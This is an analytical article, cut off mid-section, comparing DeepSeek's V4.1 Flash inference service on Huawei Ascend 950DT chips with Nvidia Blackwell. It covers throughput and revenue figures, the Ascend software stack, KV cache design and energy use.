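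## Live service on Huawei's Ascend 950 compared with Nvidia's Blackwell

DeepSeek serves one of its models to the public on groups of 128 Ascend 950DTs, far fewer than the 8,192 in Huawei's full-size pod. On 1 December 2026 it published the code for this service, with figures for its speed and revenue. These figures are the most detailed evidence so far of how Huawei's current chip performs with real users, although they cover only two hours and come from a company that works closely with Huawei.

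DeepSeek serves the model, V4.1 Flash, with DeepInfer, a program that works on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and that it first released in October, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026). The December release added the code DeepSeek uses on Ascend chips. Requests in the two hours averaged 98,440 tokens of input, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports. Prompts that long are typical of software agents, which resend the whole history of a task at every step. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 137.9 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read.

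DeepSeek compared these results with those of an unnamed competitor. Both sets in the table come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026). Throughput is per card at full load.

| | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend relative to competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Prefill, new tokens/s | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
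| Decode, tokens/s | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Revenue per card-hour, yuan | 117.9 | 318.1 | 37% |

The competitor is almost certainly a Blackwell chip, because DeepInfer's hardware requirements list only the Ascend 950 and the Nvidia chip family that includes the B200 and GB200 (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*). DeepSeek described its latency and economics on Ascend as being in the world's top tier, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. But in a call with investors in November, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, put Huawei's technology about two years behind.

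### Tokens the chip did not compute

DeepSeek also gives a much larger prefill figure, 929,600 tokens a second per card, which mostly reflects how much of the input repeats earlier requests. It includes tokens whose KV cache the service had kept from an earlier request. The card computed only 26,030 tokens a second, or 2.8 per cent of the total, which matches the reported cache hit rate of 97.2 per cent.

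Caching also explains the short wait for the first token. An average request contained about 2,760 new tokens, which one Ascend processes in about 106 milliseconds at its full-load rate. If all 98,440 tokens had been new, it would have needed at least 3.8 seconds. The competitor processes 2,760 tokens in about 35 milliseconds. This 71-millisecond difference is almost exactly the gap between the two services' waiting times, so each service probably spends the other 170 milliseconds on work that depends little on the chip, such as queueing and fetching the stored cache.

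A service whose users mostly sent new documents would need far more prefill, the stage in which the Ascend is furthest behind at full load, and its users would notice the delay.

The revenue figure also depends on caching. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices as 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. In an hour of only prefill at full speed, an Ascend would handle about 94 million new tokens, worth 93.7 yuan, and 3.25 billion cached tokens, worth 65.1 yuan. Cached tokens would therefore bring in 41 per cent of the revenue, though they need very little computation. 大G看科技 applies that share to the whole 118 yuan, which ignores what users pay for output, so 41 per cent is an upper limit.

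The true share of revenue from cached input can be roughly estimated if both columns describe the same mix of requests at the same prices. Blackwell leads the Ascend 3.0-fold in prefill and 2.4-fold in decode. For its revenue lead to be 2.7-fold, the Ascends must spend about 55 per cent of their working time on prefill. With that split and the 80 per cent load assumed in DeepSeek's revenue figure, an Ascend earns about 29 yuan an hour from cached input, 42 from new input and 47 from output. Cached input therefore brings in roughly a quarter of the total.

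The revenue comparison therefore adds little to the throughput figures. It combines the gaps in prefill and decode into one number, weighted by how much of each the traffic requires. The 37 per cent ratio is more informative than the amount in yuan, which depends on DeepSeek's price list. The two hours fell in the afternoon peak, when DeepSeek charges double, and at those prices the same card would have earned 235.8 yuan.

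### How the gap grows with load

DeepSeek's repository also has charts of the two chips at different loads. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives values that a contributor read off those charts. Both tests spread the model's experts over 64 cards and used about 130,000 tokens of context per user. Multi-token prediction guessed three tokens per step in both tests, and 75 per cent of the guesses were right. The last two columns divide each chip's output by its number of users.

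| Users per card | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s | B200, tokens/s | Ascend as share of B200 | Ascend, tokens/s per user | B200, tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

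With eight users, the Ascend and the B200 produce nearly the same output, but with 256 the B200 produces 2.8 times as much. The Ascend is close to its maximum output by 64 users. Going from 64 to 256 users raises its output by only 18 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the B200. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports a similar result for light loads, with the Ascend generating 332 tokens a second per user, 94 per cent of the competitor's speed.

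Comparing the chips at equal numbers of users understates the B200's advantage, however, because its users also get faster answers. The Ascend serves 64 users at 131 tokens a second each, while the B200 can serve 128 at 186 each, producing 2.8 times as many tokens in total. Even at the top of the table, where the chips look equal, the B200 can serve sixteen users at 350 tokens a second each, compared with the Ascend's eight at 338.

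Interpolating between the rows suggests that a B200 produces roughly three times as many tokens as an Ascend at any given speed per user from about 130 to 340 tokens a second. The estimate is least certain at the highest speeds, where small errors in reading the charts make a large difference. Near parity thus fairly describes what one user of a lightly loaded chip would notice, but not how many users the chip can serve at that speed.

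In prefill, by contrast, the Ascend's throughput stayed at about 37 per cent of the B200's as load increased, slightly better than the 33 per cent in the live figures. As the amount of text per card rose from about 8,000 to 33,000 tokens, the Ascend's throughput rose from 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second and the B200's from 79,500 to 87,500.

DeepSeek's live service handles far more users per card than the eight at the favorable end of the table. Dividing its 7,409 tokens a second per card by 137.9 per user gives about 54 users per card. 钛媒体 estimates about 64 by finding the live speed on the chart. At eight users per card, DeepSeek would need about three times as many cards to produce the same output.

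The competitor's live decode figure of 17,840 tokens a second nearly matches the B200's charted output with 64 users. If the competitor's chip was serving 64 users, each received about 280 tokens a second, twice as many as each Ascend user. The published 2.4-fold gap would then understate the difference, which would be closer to threefold at equal speed per user.

### Compared with the specifications

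The B200's specified peak 8-bit arithmetic speed is 4.5 times the 950DT's, and its memory bandwidth is 1.9 times the 950DT's. The first ratio uses the 950DT speed that Huawei's chairman announced in 2025, 1,000 trillion operations a second. 钛媒体 lists 804 trillion, which would raise the arithmetic ratio to 5.6. By the roofline rule, the B200 should be about 5 times as fast in prefill and about twice as fast in decode.

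The Ascend does better than that in prefill, where the measured gap is only about threefold, because the B200 uses a smaller share of its peak speed. 赵 reports that in DeepSeek's own attention code, the B200 reaches 1,350 trillion operations a second during prefill, or 30 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, while the Ascend reaches 425 trillion, or 53 per cent. DeepSeek's deployment guide also recommends spreading prefill over as few cards as memory allows, to save time on communication, even if some arithmetic capacity sits idle. An operator who tuned a Blackwell service for bulk work instead might widen the gap.

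The prediction is too simple for decode, where the B200's extra bandwidth brings almost no benefit with eight users per card. Each step yields about three tokens because of the guesses, so a step takes roughly 9 milliseconds on the Ascend and 8 on the B200. If reading memory took up most of that time, the B200 would be nearly twice as fast. 钛媒体 attributes the small gap to software that cuts the amount of data the Ascend has to move. That may help, but more likely both chips spend most of a lightly loaded step on fixed delays, such as exchanging messages with other cards and starting each calculation.

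A card must read the same weights at each step however many users it serves, which also explains how a 1.9-fold lead in bandwidth can become a nearly threefold lead in users served at the same speed. Suppose each step requires reading 10 GB of weights, plus 0.2 GB of cache for each user. In a 5-millisecond step, a 950DT can read 20 GB, enough for the weights and 50 users' caches. A B200 can read 38.5 GB, enough for the weights and about 140 users' caches.

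At heavy load, arithmetic begins to limit the Ascend as well. When multi-token prediction guesses three tokens, the chip must process four tokens per user at every step, so its arithmetic units reach their limit at about a quarter as many users as they would without guessing. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports the same effect on an AMD chip, where multi-token prediction helped at light loads but slowed large batches. In DeepSeek's service, weak arithmetic therefore hardly matters for decode until a card serves more than a few dozen users.

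### Evidence from outside DeepSeek

SemiAnalysis, the research firm for which Shan and colleagues wrote, has followed the 950DT since DeepSeek released the V4 models in April 2026. Its June article examined a recording of three decode steps of V4 Flash on 16 of the chips, which exchanged tokens among experts while other calculations continued. Shan and colleagues concluded that only Huawei and Nvidia had working, optimised software on the day of the release. Part of DeepSeek's public service had run on Huawei chips since that day.

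TSMC makes AMD's MI355X with a much newer process than SMIC has, but on the day DeepSeek released V4, the chip gave each user only one or two tokens a second with the larger V4 Pro. AMD's engineers improved its throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. For those first weeks, Huawei's Ascend 950 was more useful for serving the new model because it had better software, despite its older process.

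But a recording of 16 chips cannot show how many users they could serve. Shan and colleagues said in June that they had performance figures from Huawei and would compare the 950DT with the H200 and B200 under the same test conditions. SemiAnalysis called Huawei's software mature in an October article on the two companies. This supports the view that the chips work well in service, but it doesn't show how far they trail Nvidia's.

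SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that repeatedly tests accelerators with publicly available software. Its June results for V4 Pro covered Nvidia and AMD chips. They show how quickly software improves, which is one reason to be careful with DeepSeek's ratios. In about six weeks, the B200's output at 50 tokens a second per user rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level on the same hardware. An equal gain on only one side of DeepSeek's comparison would move the ratio from 37 per cent to 22 or 63 per cent, depending on which side gained.

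The comparison also depends on which Nvidia system the Ascend is measured against. DeepSeek's charts name the B200, but the competitor in its revenue table could be either the B200 or the GB200. In an early test, a GB200 rack, with its larger scale-up domain, produced up to five times as many tokens per chip as ordinary B200 servers. If the competitor was a B200 in eight-chip servers, Nvidia's rack systems would probably beat the Ascend by more than the table suggests.

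In December 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax made the bolder claim that its throughput was on a par with that of Nvidia's GB300. The comparison used different models, so it can't separate the chip's effect on throughput from the model's. A chip with half the bandwidth of its rival can match it in decode if its model reads half as many bytes per token.

Huawei's own results show how large that effect can be. In 2025 the Ascend 910C decoded DeepSeek-R1 at 1,943 tokens a second per chip and about 20 per user. The 950DT now decodes V4.1 Flash at 7,409 per chip and 138 per user, with much longer prompts. Output per chip has almost quadrupled, while memory bandwidth has risen by only a quarter, so most of the gain must come from the model and the software.

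Some claims of parity are not based on measurements. The headline of 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) claims that the 950DT outperforms the B300 on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. According to the article, a commentator outside China worked this out from the chips' specifications, and the advantage was in tokens per watt.

DeepSeek's figures are much better evidence than these, because they compare the same model and serving program on both chips. But they come from one company and cover one model, and DeepSeek designed the V4 family partly for Ascend chips, so another developer's model might run less well on them. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports that DeepSeek says Chinese companies can use the new code to run its models equally well on their own Ascends. That makes the results easier to check than most vendors' figures. According to 钛媒体, the public version leaves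 out some hand-tuned code and can be up to 5 per cent slower.

### What the revenue leaves out

DeepSeek published no figures for the cost of the cards or the electricity they use, so revenue of 118 yuan an hour does not show whether the Ascend is the better purchase. 大G看科技 calculates that an Ascend gives a better return than the competitor if its total cost, including power and maintenance, is below 37.1 per cent of the competitor's.

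Prices in China appear to meet that condition. 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) gives monthly rents of 90,000 yuan for a 950DT server and 335,000 yuan for a B200 server. If both servers hold the same number of cards, an Ascend card rents for 27 per cent of the price of a B200. This is weak evidence, since the same article misreports DeepSeek's revenue figure as a cost.

The investment research firm Bernstein reached a similar conclusion, according to 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026). Using DeepSeek's revenue figures and assuming 60 per cent utilisation, it estimated that an Ascend 950 cluster pays for itself in 11.4 months and a GB200 cluster in 18. Given the difference in revenue, these periods imply that a GB200 costs a Chinese buyer more than four times as much per card as an Ascend.

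Most of that difference comes from scarcity. Bernstein estimates that a GB200 costs three times as much in China as in the US. If the whole investment fell to a third, a GB200 cluster would pay for itself in about six months instead of 18, well ahead of the Ascend. 快科技 also says the GB200 would clearly have the cost advantage without the mark-up.

The same estimate gives a rough idea of what restricted access to Nvidia's chips costs a Chinese operator. At the same token prices, the operator has to invest 11.4 months of revenue if it buys Ascends, and would invest about six if it could buy GB200s at US prices. By this measure, serving V4.1 Flash on the best available Chinese chip takes nearly twice as much capital per token. This handicap is much smaller than the fivefold gap in arithmetic speed, but the estimate applies only to operators who can get enough Ascends.

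## Software, and models designed for scarce memory

Engineers from DeepSeek and Huawei worked together to tune DeepSeek's Ascend service, for a model family that DeepSeek had designed partly for the chip. Most buyers of Ascend chips have no such help. The performance they get depends on the software that Huawei and open-source developers provide, and on how much memory their models need.

### From the model to the chip

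Four layers of software connect a model to the chip that runs it. The lowest consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A good kernel fetches the next piece of data while the arithmetic units work on the current one, and splits the work to suit the chip. Shan and Patel timed memory reads on an Ascend 950PR with 56 vector cores, the units that do simple operations on lists of numbers. The delay was 182 nanoseconds when they split the work into 56 blocks and 391 when they split it into 64, apparently because the last eight blocks waited for a second round. Huawei sorts its 950s into variants with different numbers of working cores, so a split that suits one variant can be slow on another.

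A compiler turns the model's description, usually written in PyTorch, into a sequence of kernels. It can merge several operations into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Starting a kernel also takes time. Suppose a decode step needs 600 kernels and the server's ordinary processor takes 5 microseconds to start each one. If the chip has to wait for each start, that adds 3 milliseconds, more than the 2.5 milliseconds a 950DT needs to read 10 GB of weights. Graph capture removes most of this delay by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it at every step.

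A communication library moves data between chips. In the 2025 tests of CloudMatrix, messages to experts travelled at little more than a quarter of the links' rated speed. 赵 reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek's library for the Ascend 950 reached 90 to 95 per cent of the physical limit with 8 to 32 cards. The chips and test conditions differed, so better software explains only part of the improvement.

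The top layer, the serving engine, decides which requests to batch together, where to keep their caches and how to spread the model over the cards. In a DeepSeek test described by 钛媒体, spreading the experts over 64 cards instead of eight raised throughput at every load because each card had fewer weights to read. The nearly fivefold difference between two serving programs on the same Nvidia rack shows how much performance a weak engine can waste.

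Losses in the four layers multiply. If kernels run at 80 per cent of peak speed for 70 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of their work goes on requests that fail, the service gets about half of what the chip could do (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9).

### CUDA and CANN

CUDA and CANN each include kernels, a compiler and a communication library, and open-source serving engines run on top of both. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) compares the two platforms and describes two attempts to serve large models on Ascend chips. The table follows that comparison and adds Huawei's own serving engine, MindIE, using information from Huawei.

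| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | Difference for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | more data movement to program by hand |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN and others | CANN operator library | fewer operations and combinations covered |
| Compiler and graph capture | TorchInductor, CUDA Graph | ACL Graph | no automatic generation of missing kernels while the model runs |
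| Communication | NCCL | HCCL | newer and less tested combinations with other features |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang, MindIE | features arrive later and change between versions |

The hardware accounts for some of the extra work. An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices, others for simpler operations, and an engine that moves data between memories. Nvidia's chips automate more of the coordination between such parts. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend machines, lists what the programmer of an Ascend matrix kernel must choose: block sizes at two levels of memory, how to divide the work among cores, the order of the loops, and the number of buffers. Six such choices with four options each would give 4,096 versions of one kernel. The programmer must also write a second program, which runs on the server's processor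 and schedules the work on the chip.

### An ordinary deployment

Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek-V4 working on their chips on its release day in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Yu's study, dated 10 July, shows that a user could still have a lot of work to do after such an announcement.

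Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices of 64 GB each. It ran two versions of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on vLLM-Ascend, a plug-in that adapts the open-source engine vLLM to Huawei's chips. The first, a text model with 8-bit weights, took up about 300 GB and graded twenty other language models' answers to tens of thousands of questions about values and safety. The second, which could also read images, took up about 540 GB at 16 bits and answered exam questions with pictures.

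Yu had to make twelve patches to the plug-in's source code to get both models running correctly. Some of the faults stopped the engine from starting, but others appeared only later. For example, the plug-in reserved memory for part of the attention data only if the model had the text model's name, so the image model started normally and then crashed on its first real prompt. Another fault gave wrong output without any error message. When half the layers ran on one group of eight devices and half on another, the plug-in merged several parallel versions of each token's data at the boundary and then copied the result, so all the versions became identical. Yu recommends comparing intermediate results with a trusted implementation, because the engine can start successfully despite faults of this kind.

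Yu also had to turn off several features that speed up serving. For the image model, these were graph capture, a kernel that combined expert calculations with communication, and a method of dividing token data among devices, which no longer matched because the image data arrived undivided. On the text model, Yu tried multi-token prediction with one guessed token and concluded that the safest configuration left it off. Leaving it off can slow generation considerably, since guessing tokens gave about three tokens per decode step in DeepSeek's own tests on the 950DT.

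Under sustained load, kernel instructions sometimes pointed to out-of-range memory addresses, and the engine crashed. Yu could not trace these faults, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary, which took several minutes. Yu gives no fault rate, so the total downtime is hard to judge. If each restart took five minutes, one fault a day would make the service unavailable 0.3 per cent of the time, and one an hour would make it unavailable 8 per cent of the time.

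Throughput on the text model peaked at about four request streams. With six, dozens of requests were waiting, more of them timed out, and the output of each stream had fallen to about a fifth. Each stream must have carried many requests, since six streams of one request each could not leave dozens waiting. Yu set the engine to accept 128 requests at a time. If each stream carried about 32, four streams would reach that limit and six would leave about 64 requests waiting. But a queue alone should not reduce total output. Yu attributes the drop to the kernel library and the scheduler, and work wasted on requests that timed out may have added to it.

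SGLang, the other main open-source engine, seems to handle a far heavier load. It publishes settings for the text model on eight cards of the 910C's generation, which have 16 dies between them. Its test sends 160 requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and aims for 50 milliseconds per token. With 16 cards, it sends 800 requests. Multi-token prediction stays on, with six or seven tokens per guess. SGLang lists no measured throughput, but if the eight-card machine met its target, it would produce about 3,200 tokens a second. The settings also support Yu's complaint about complexity, since the command for eight cards sets 31 environment variables, seven of which switch off optimisations, including two TileLang kernels.

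Yu's findings are limited to one machine and one line of engine versions, 0.13, and by May developers of the plug-in were testing it against vLLM 0.20.2. Yu deliberately chose models that use the newest and least tested features, so simpler models should cause less trouble. The performance figures are rough observations from daily use, and Yu ran no matching test on Nvidia chips, where a new model can also expose faults in an engine. Both services eventually worked, and the image model scored 57.8 per cent on the MMMU exam benchmark, at least as good as the reference version.

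Yu concludes that engineering effort costs more than the hardware. The study counts patches but not hours or wages, so it supports that conclusion only loosely. Still, a second case, the open-source project *ds4 ascend*, fits the general pattern. Its developer split V4-Flash across two Ascend devices and wrote kernels to give correct results, leaving speed for later. If an operation has no Ascend kernel, the program can stop with an error instead of silently running the operation on the server's slow processor.

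### What the specialists achieved

The six tools that DeepSeek released for Ascend on 30 September 2026 match tools it had already published for Nvidia chips. The most important is TileLang, a language for writing kernels. The programmer describes a calculation on blocks of data, called tiles, and a compiler generates the detailed instructions. On Ascend, TileLang wraps the low-level instructions of Ascend C. DeepSeek claims that TileLang is simpler to program than CUDA and that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version (龙, *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*). The other tools cover matrix multiplication, communication, attention, simple vector operations and data selection.

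DeepSeek also designed TileLang to match the results of hand-written CUDA code bit for bit on Nvidia chips, according to its paper on the model family, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). An exact match gives engineers a reference that helps them find silent errors like the one Yu met.

In late November DeepSeek reported that its Ascend 950 software reached 98.5 per cent of the hardware limit in prefill and 86.1 per cent in decode, up from 95 and 83 per cent in September. These percentages describe the sparse-attention kernels in a library called FlashMLA (东方财富网, *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升*, 2026). They don't cover the rest of the model, communication between cards or time spent waiting.

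The percentages correspond to speeds of 425 and 372 trillion operations a second, which implies a limit of about 432 trillion. That is less than half of the 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second Huawei advertises, because the chip converts the cached data to 16 bits before multiplying it. In decode, the conversion can also slow the kernel, since the matrix unit may have to wait for unpacked data.

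A kernel can also reach a high percentage of the limit on a slow chip. *AMLA* (2025) reports a decode attention kernel that reached 86.8 per cent of the limit on the older Ascend 910, almost the same share as DeepSeek's kernel on the 950. The 910 kernel ran at 614 trillion operations a second, compared with 372 trillion on the 950, whose dies are smaller. On Nvidia's B200, FlashMLA runs at 1,350 trillion in prefill and 1,024 trillion in decode, about three times the speed on the Ascend 950. If the B200's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak, those speeds are only 60 and 46 per cent of its limit, which leaves Nvidia's users more room to improve.

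Making a kernel faster speeds up the whole service by much less. Between September and November, DeepSeek's decode kernel became 3.3 per cent faster. If attention takes 30 per cent of a decode step, the step becomes 1 per cent shorter. Leaving the hand-tuned code out of the public version slows the decode kernel by 5 to 10 per cent, 钛媒体 reports, but the whole service by at most 5 per cent.

DeepSeek's live results are therefore the better evidence that specialists can make the chip useful. The kernel percentages mainly show that further kernel tuning can't make attention much faster. This is mixed news for Ascend's chances of catching up, because the next large gain in attention speed has to come from new hardware or a model that needs less attention work.

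### Why users get such different results

A top laboratory can spread the cost of tuning software over many chips. At $20,000 a card, the price Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950, a fleet of 10,000 costs $200 million. Software that raises the fleet's throughput by 10 per cent is worth about $20 million, enough to pay a large team. For an owner of 16 cards, the same gain is worth $32,000, less than the cost of one engineer.

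DeepSeek also runs a few models of its own design, while a university or hospital may want to combine a text model with an image reader, as Yu did. Each new combination of features can run untested code. And DeepSeek has direct help from Huawei, which worked with it on the kernels and the 128-card system. An engineer who works on AI infrastructure told 凤凰网科技 that chip companies and model developers usually cannot adapt their products to each other so closely, because it would add a lot of work.

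Open code makes some of this work available to other companies, but unevenly. According to *DeepInfer* (2026), a post on the PyTorch Korea forum, DeepSeek's October release supported only V4.1 Flash and left out the system that stores KV caches, the separation of prefill from decode, and load balancing between copies of the model. The post recommends vLLM or SGLang to teams that need a working service. In December DeepSeek added Ascend code for tasks such as scheduling work while the chip is busy. A company serving V4.1 Flash on 950s can now copy much of DeepSeek's method, but Yu's older 910s are not listed as supported.

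Huawei has also open-sourced part of its platform. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* describes the release, presented in August 2026, which covers a layer of Huawei's compiler and a version of Triton, a kernel language that many Nvidia programmers already know. Outside developers can now repair or extend code that previously only Huawei could change.

Shared software layers reduce the number of separate adaptations needed. Adapting ten models separately to five makes of chip takes 50 jobs. With a common layer in between, each model and each chip needs adapting only once, for a total of 15 jobs. FlagOS, an open-source project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, aims to provide such a layer, with a common kernel library, compiler and communication library for many makes of chip. DeepLink, an earlier Chinese project, defines a standard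 set of operations that a serving engine can call on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX.

Such layers help much more with getting a model running than with making it run fast. Each chip still needs a good attention kernel behind the common interface, whether written by hand or generated by a compiler. TileLang could help, because other Chinese chipmakers are adopting it. Moore Threads' *Source code for mate.flashmla* shows that the company wrote part of its own FlashMLA in TileLang. But the block sizes and buffers that suit an Ascend will seldom suit a Moore Threads chip. Most of Yu's patches also concerned the serving engine, where a shared kernel library would have made no difference.

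AI agents that write and tune code may narrow the gap faster, because they reduce the labour that ordinary users cannot afford. In AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel*, an agent made a prefill attention kernel 9.1 times as fast in one configuration and 6.9 times as fast in another. The resulting kernel passed all 304 accuracy tests, which AMD took from DeepSeek's FlashMLA. Speedups that large suggest that the original kernel was slow, but most users also start with slow kernels. *SLAI T-Rex* describes a similar agent built for Ascend kernels, and the vLLM plug-in's developers use an agent to keep up with changes in vLLM.

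### Models that need less memory

Developers can also design the model to suit the chip. The simplest method is to store each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits, Yu's image model took up 34 GB of the 59 GB available on each device and the image reader took another 2 GB, which left 23 GB for caches and working data. At 8 bits, the weights would take 17 GB and leave 40 GB, so a device could hold the caches of up to 1.7 times as many users. Reading the weights at each decode step would also take half as long. The Ascend 950 can go down to 4 bits, which halves the weights' size and reading time again, though each reduction risks making the model less accurate.

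For long conversations, compressing the KV cache saves more. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models have 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Standard attention at 16 bits would store, for each token:

2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4.0 MB

DeepSeek's latent attention instead stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per layer, which all the heads share:

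61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70 KB

Tan (2025), the director of a Huawei laboratory, gives the same 70 KB figure in slides. Tan puts the saving at up to 93.3 per cent, which implies a comparison with a cache of about 1 MB per token. The saving in this calculation is larger, at 98 per cent. Many models already reduce the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters is one of them, and it needs about 0.33 MB per token.

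V4.1 Flash must use far less than 70 KB of cache per token. In DeepSeek's load tests, one 950DT served 256 users with about 130,000 tokens each, or 33 million tokens in total. If the card held all their caches in its 144 GB of memory, each token took up at most 4.3 KB, and less than that if the weights shared the same memory. The table applies the three figures to an input of 98,440 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's live service.

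| | Cache per token | Cache for 98,440 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3 with standard attention | 4.0 MB | 394 GB |
| V3 with latent attention | 70 KB | 6.9 GB |
| V4.1 Flash, estimated upper limit | 4.3 KB | 0.43 GB |

With standard attention, the cache for a single conversation would need almost three 950DTs. V3's latent attention would let one card hold the caches of about 20 conversations if it stored nothing else, far fewer than the 54 users per card that DeepSeek's live figures imply.

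FlashMLA can store the cache in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which explains at most a fourfold reduction from V3's 16 bits. The remaining factor of four or more must come from the model's design. Part of it comes from sliding-window attention, which compares each token only with the most recent ones, so the chip can discard older tokens from that part of the cache.

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the chip reads. A quick first pass scores the earlier tokens, and the full calculation then uses only those with the highest scores. If the model picks 2,000 out of 98,440 tokens, the full calculation reads about 2 per cent of the cache, though the scoring also requires some reading. Compression saves both bandwidth and space, whereas sparse attention saves only bandwidth, because the service still has to keep the whole cache for later tokens, which may need any part of it.

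### Caches on solid-state drives

A small cache is also easier to store outside the accelerator. When a user pauses, the service can move the conversation's cache to solid-state drives and bring it back for the next request. At 4.3 KB per token, the cache for 98,440 tokens takes about 60 milliseconds to load from a drive that reads 7 GB a second. Computing it again would take a 950DT more than 3 seconds. At V3's 70 KB per token, loading would take about a second, and the drives would hold one-sixteenth as many conversations.

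DeepSeek does this on a large scale. According to *DeepInfer*, its cache storage system holds about 100 pebibytes, or 113 million GB, and one cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day. If 2.8 per cent of those tokens are new, as in the two hours of live figures, about 4.3 trillion a day need storing. At 4.3 KB each, the system can hold six days' worth. That fits the three to seven days for which, according to 钛媒体, DeepSeek keeps most cached data. It keeps the sliding-window part for only about 180 seconds, but more than 98 per cent of the time that part is still cached when needed.

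中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) reports that MiniMax uses sparse attention and a cache on solid-state drives to cut the cost of M4, its new trillion-parameter model. Drives are much too slow to replace high-bandwidth memory during decode if the chip must read the whole cache for every token. In the example above, reading a single user's cache at each step would take 60 milliseconds from drives, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds from a 950DT's own memory. With sparse attention, a service could leave most of the cache on the drives and fetch only the parts it needs, but it would have to predict them early enough to hide the delay. It is easier to use drives to store caches between requests, as DeepSeek does.

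### Nvidia's users gain too

None of these methods is specific to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's FlashMLA and DeepInfer run on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and MiniMax has sparse-attention kernels for Blackwell that work with 8-bit and 4-bit data. 凤凰网科技 recounts a story from Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, in which Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice and they suggested improvements to the design of Nvidia's chips.

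If a new model needs half as many bytes per token, both an Ascend and a B200 can decode up to twice as fast, and the ratio between their speeds stays the same. At heavy load the ratio can move in Nvidia's favour, because a smaller cache lets each card serve more users until arithmetic becomes the limit. Four-bit formats also help both chips, but the B300's lead in arithmetic is widest in those formats.

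Efficient models therefore won't close the gap with Nvidia, but they help deployment by letting a fixed stock of chips serve more people. With V3's cache, a 950DT could hold at most 15 users with 130,000 tokens each, and with V4.1 Flash it served 256. That gain is several times larger than the threefold difference in speed between the Ascend and the B200, and a Chinese operator benefits from it even if Nvidia's customers do too.

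Longer tasks can use up these savings. A software agent working with a million tokens of history needs up to 4.3 GB of cache even at V4.1 Flash's rate, and a 950DT can hold at most 33 such caches.

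## Energy use and the price of electricity

Serving more users on each chip also reduces the electricity used per user, because a chip draws much of its power regardless of how many users share it. These savings matter more for chips made with older processes, which use more energy for each calculation. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of a token in China, and it limits a service only where a site cannot get enough power.

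### Energy per operation

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a small capacitance. The energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. A newer process lowers the capacitance by shrinking the transistors and the wires between them, and often lets the chip run at a lower voltage. Cutting the capacitance and the voltage by 10 per cent each cuts the energy per switch by about 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73).

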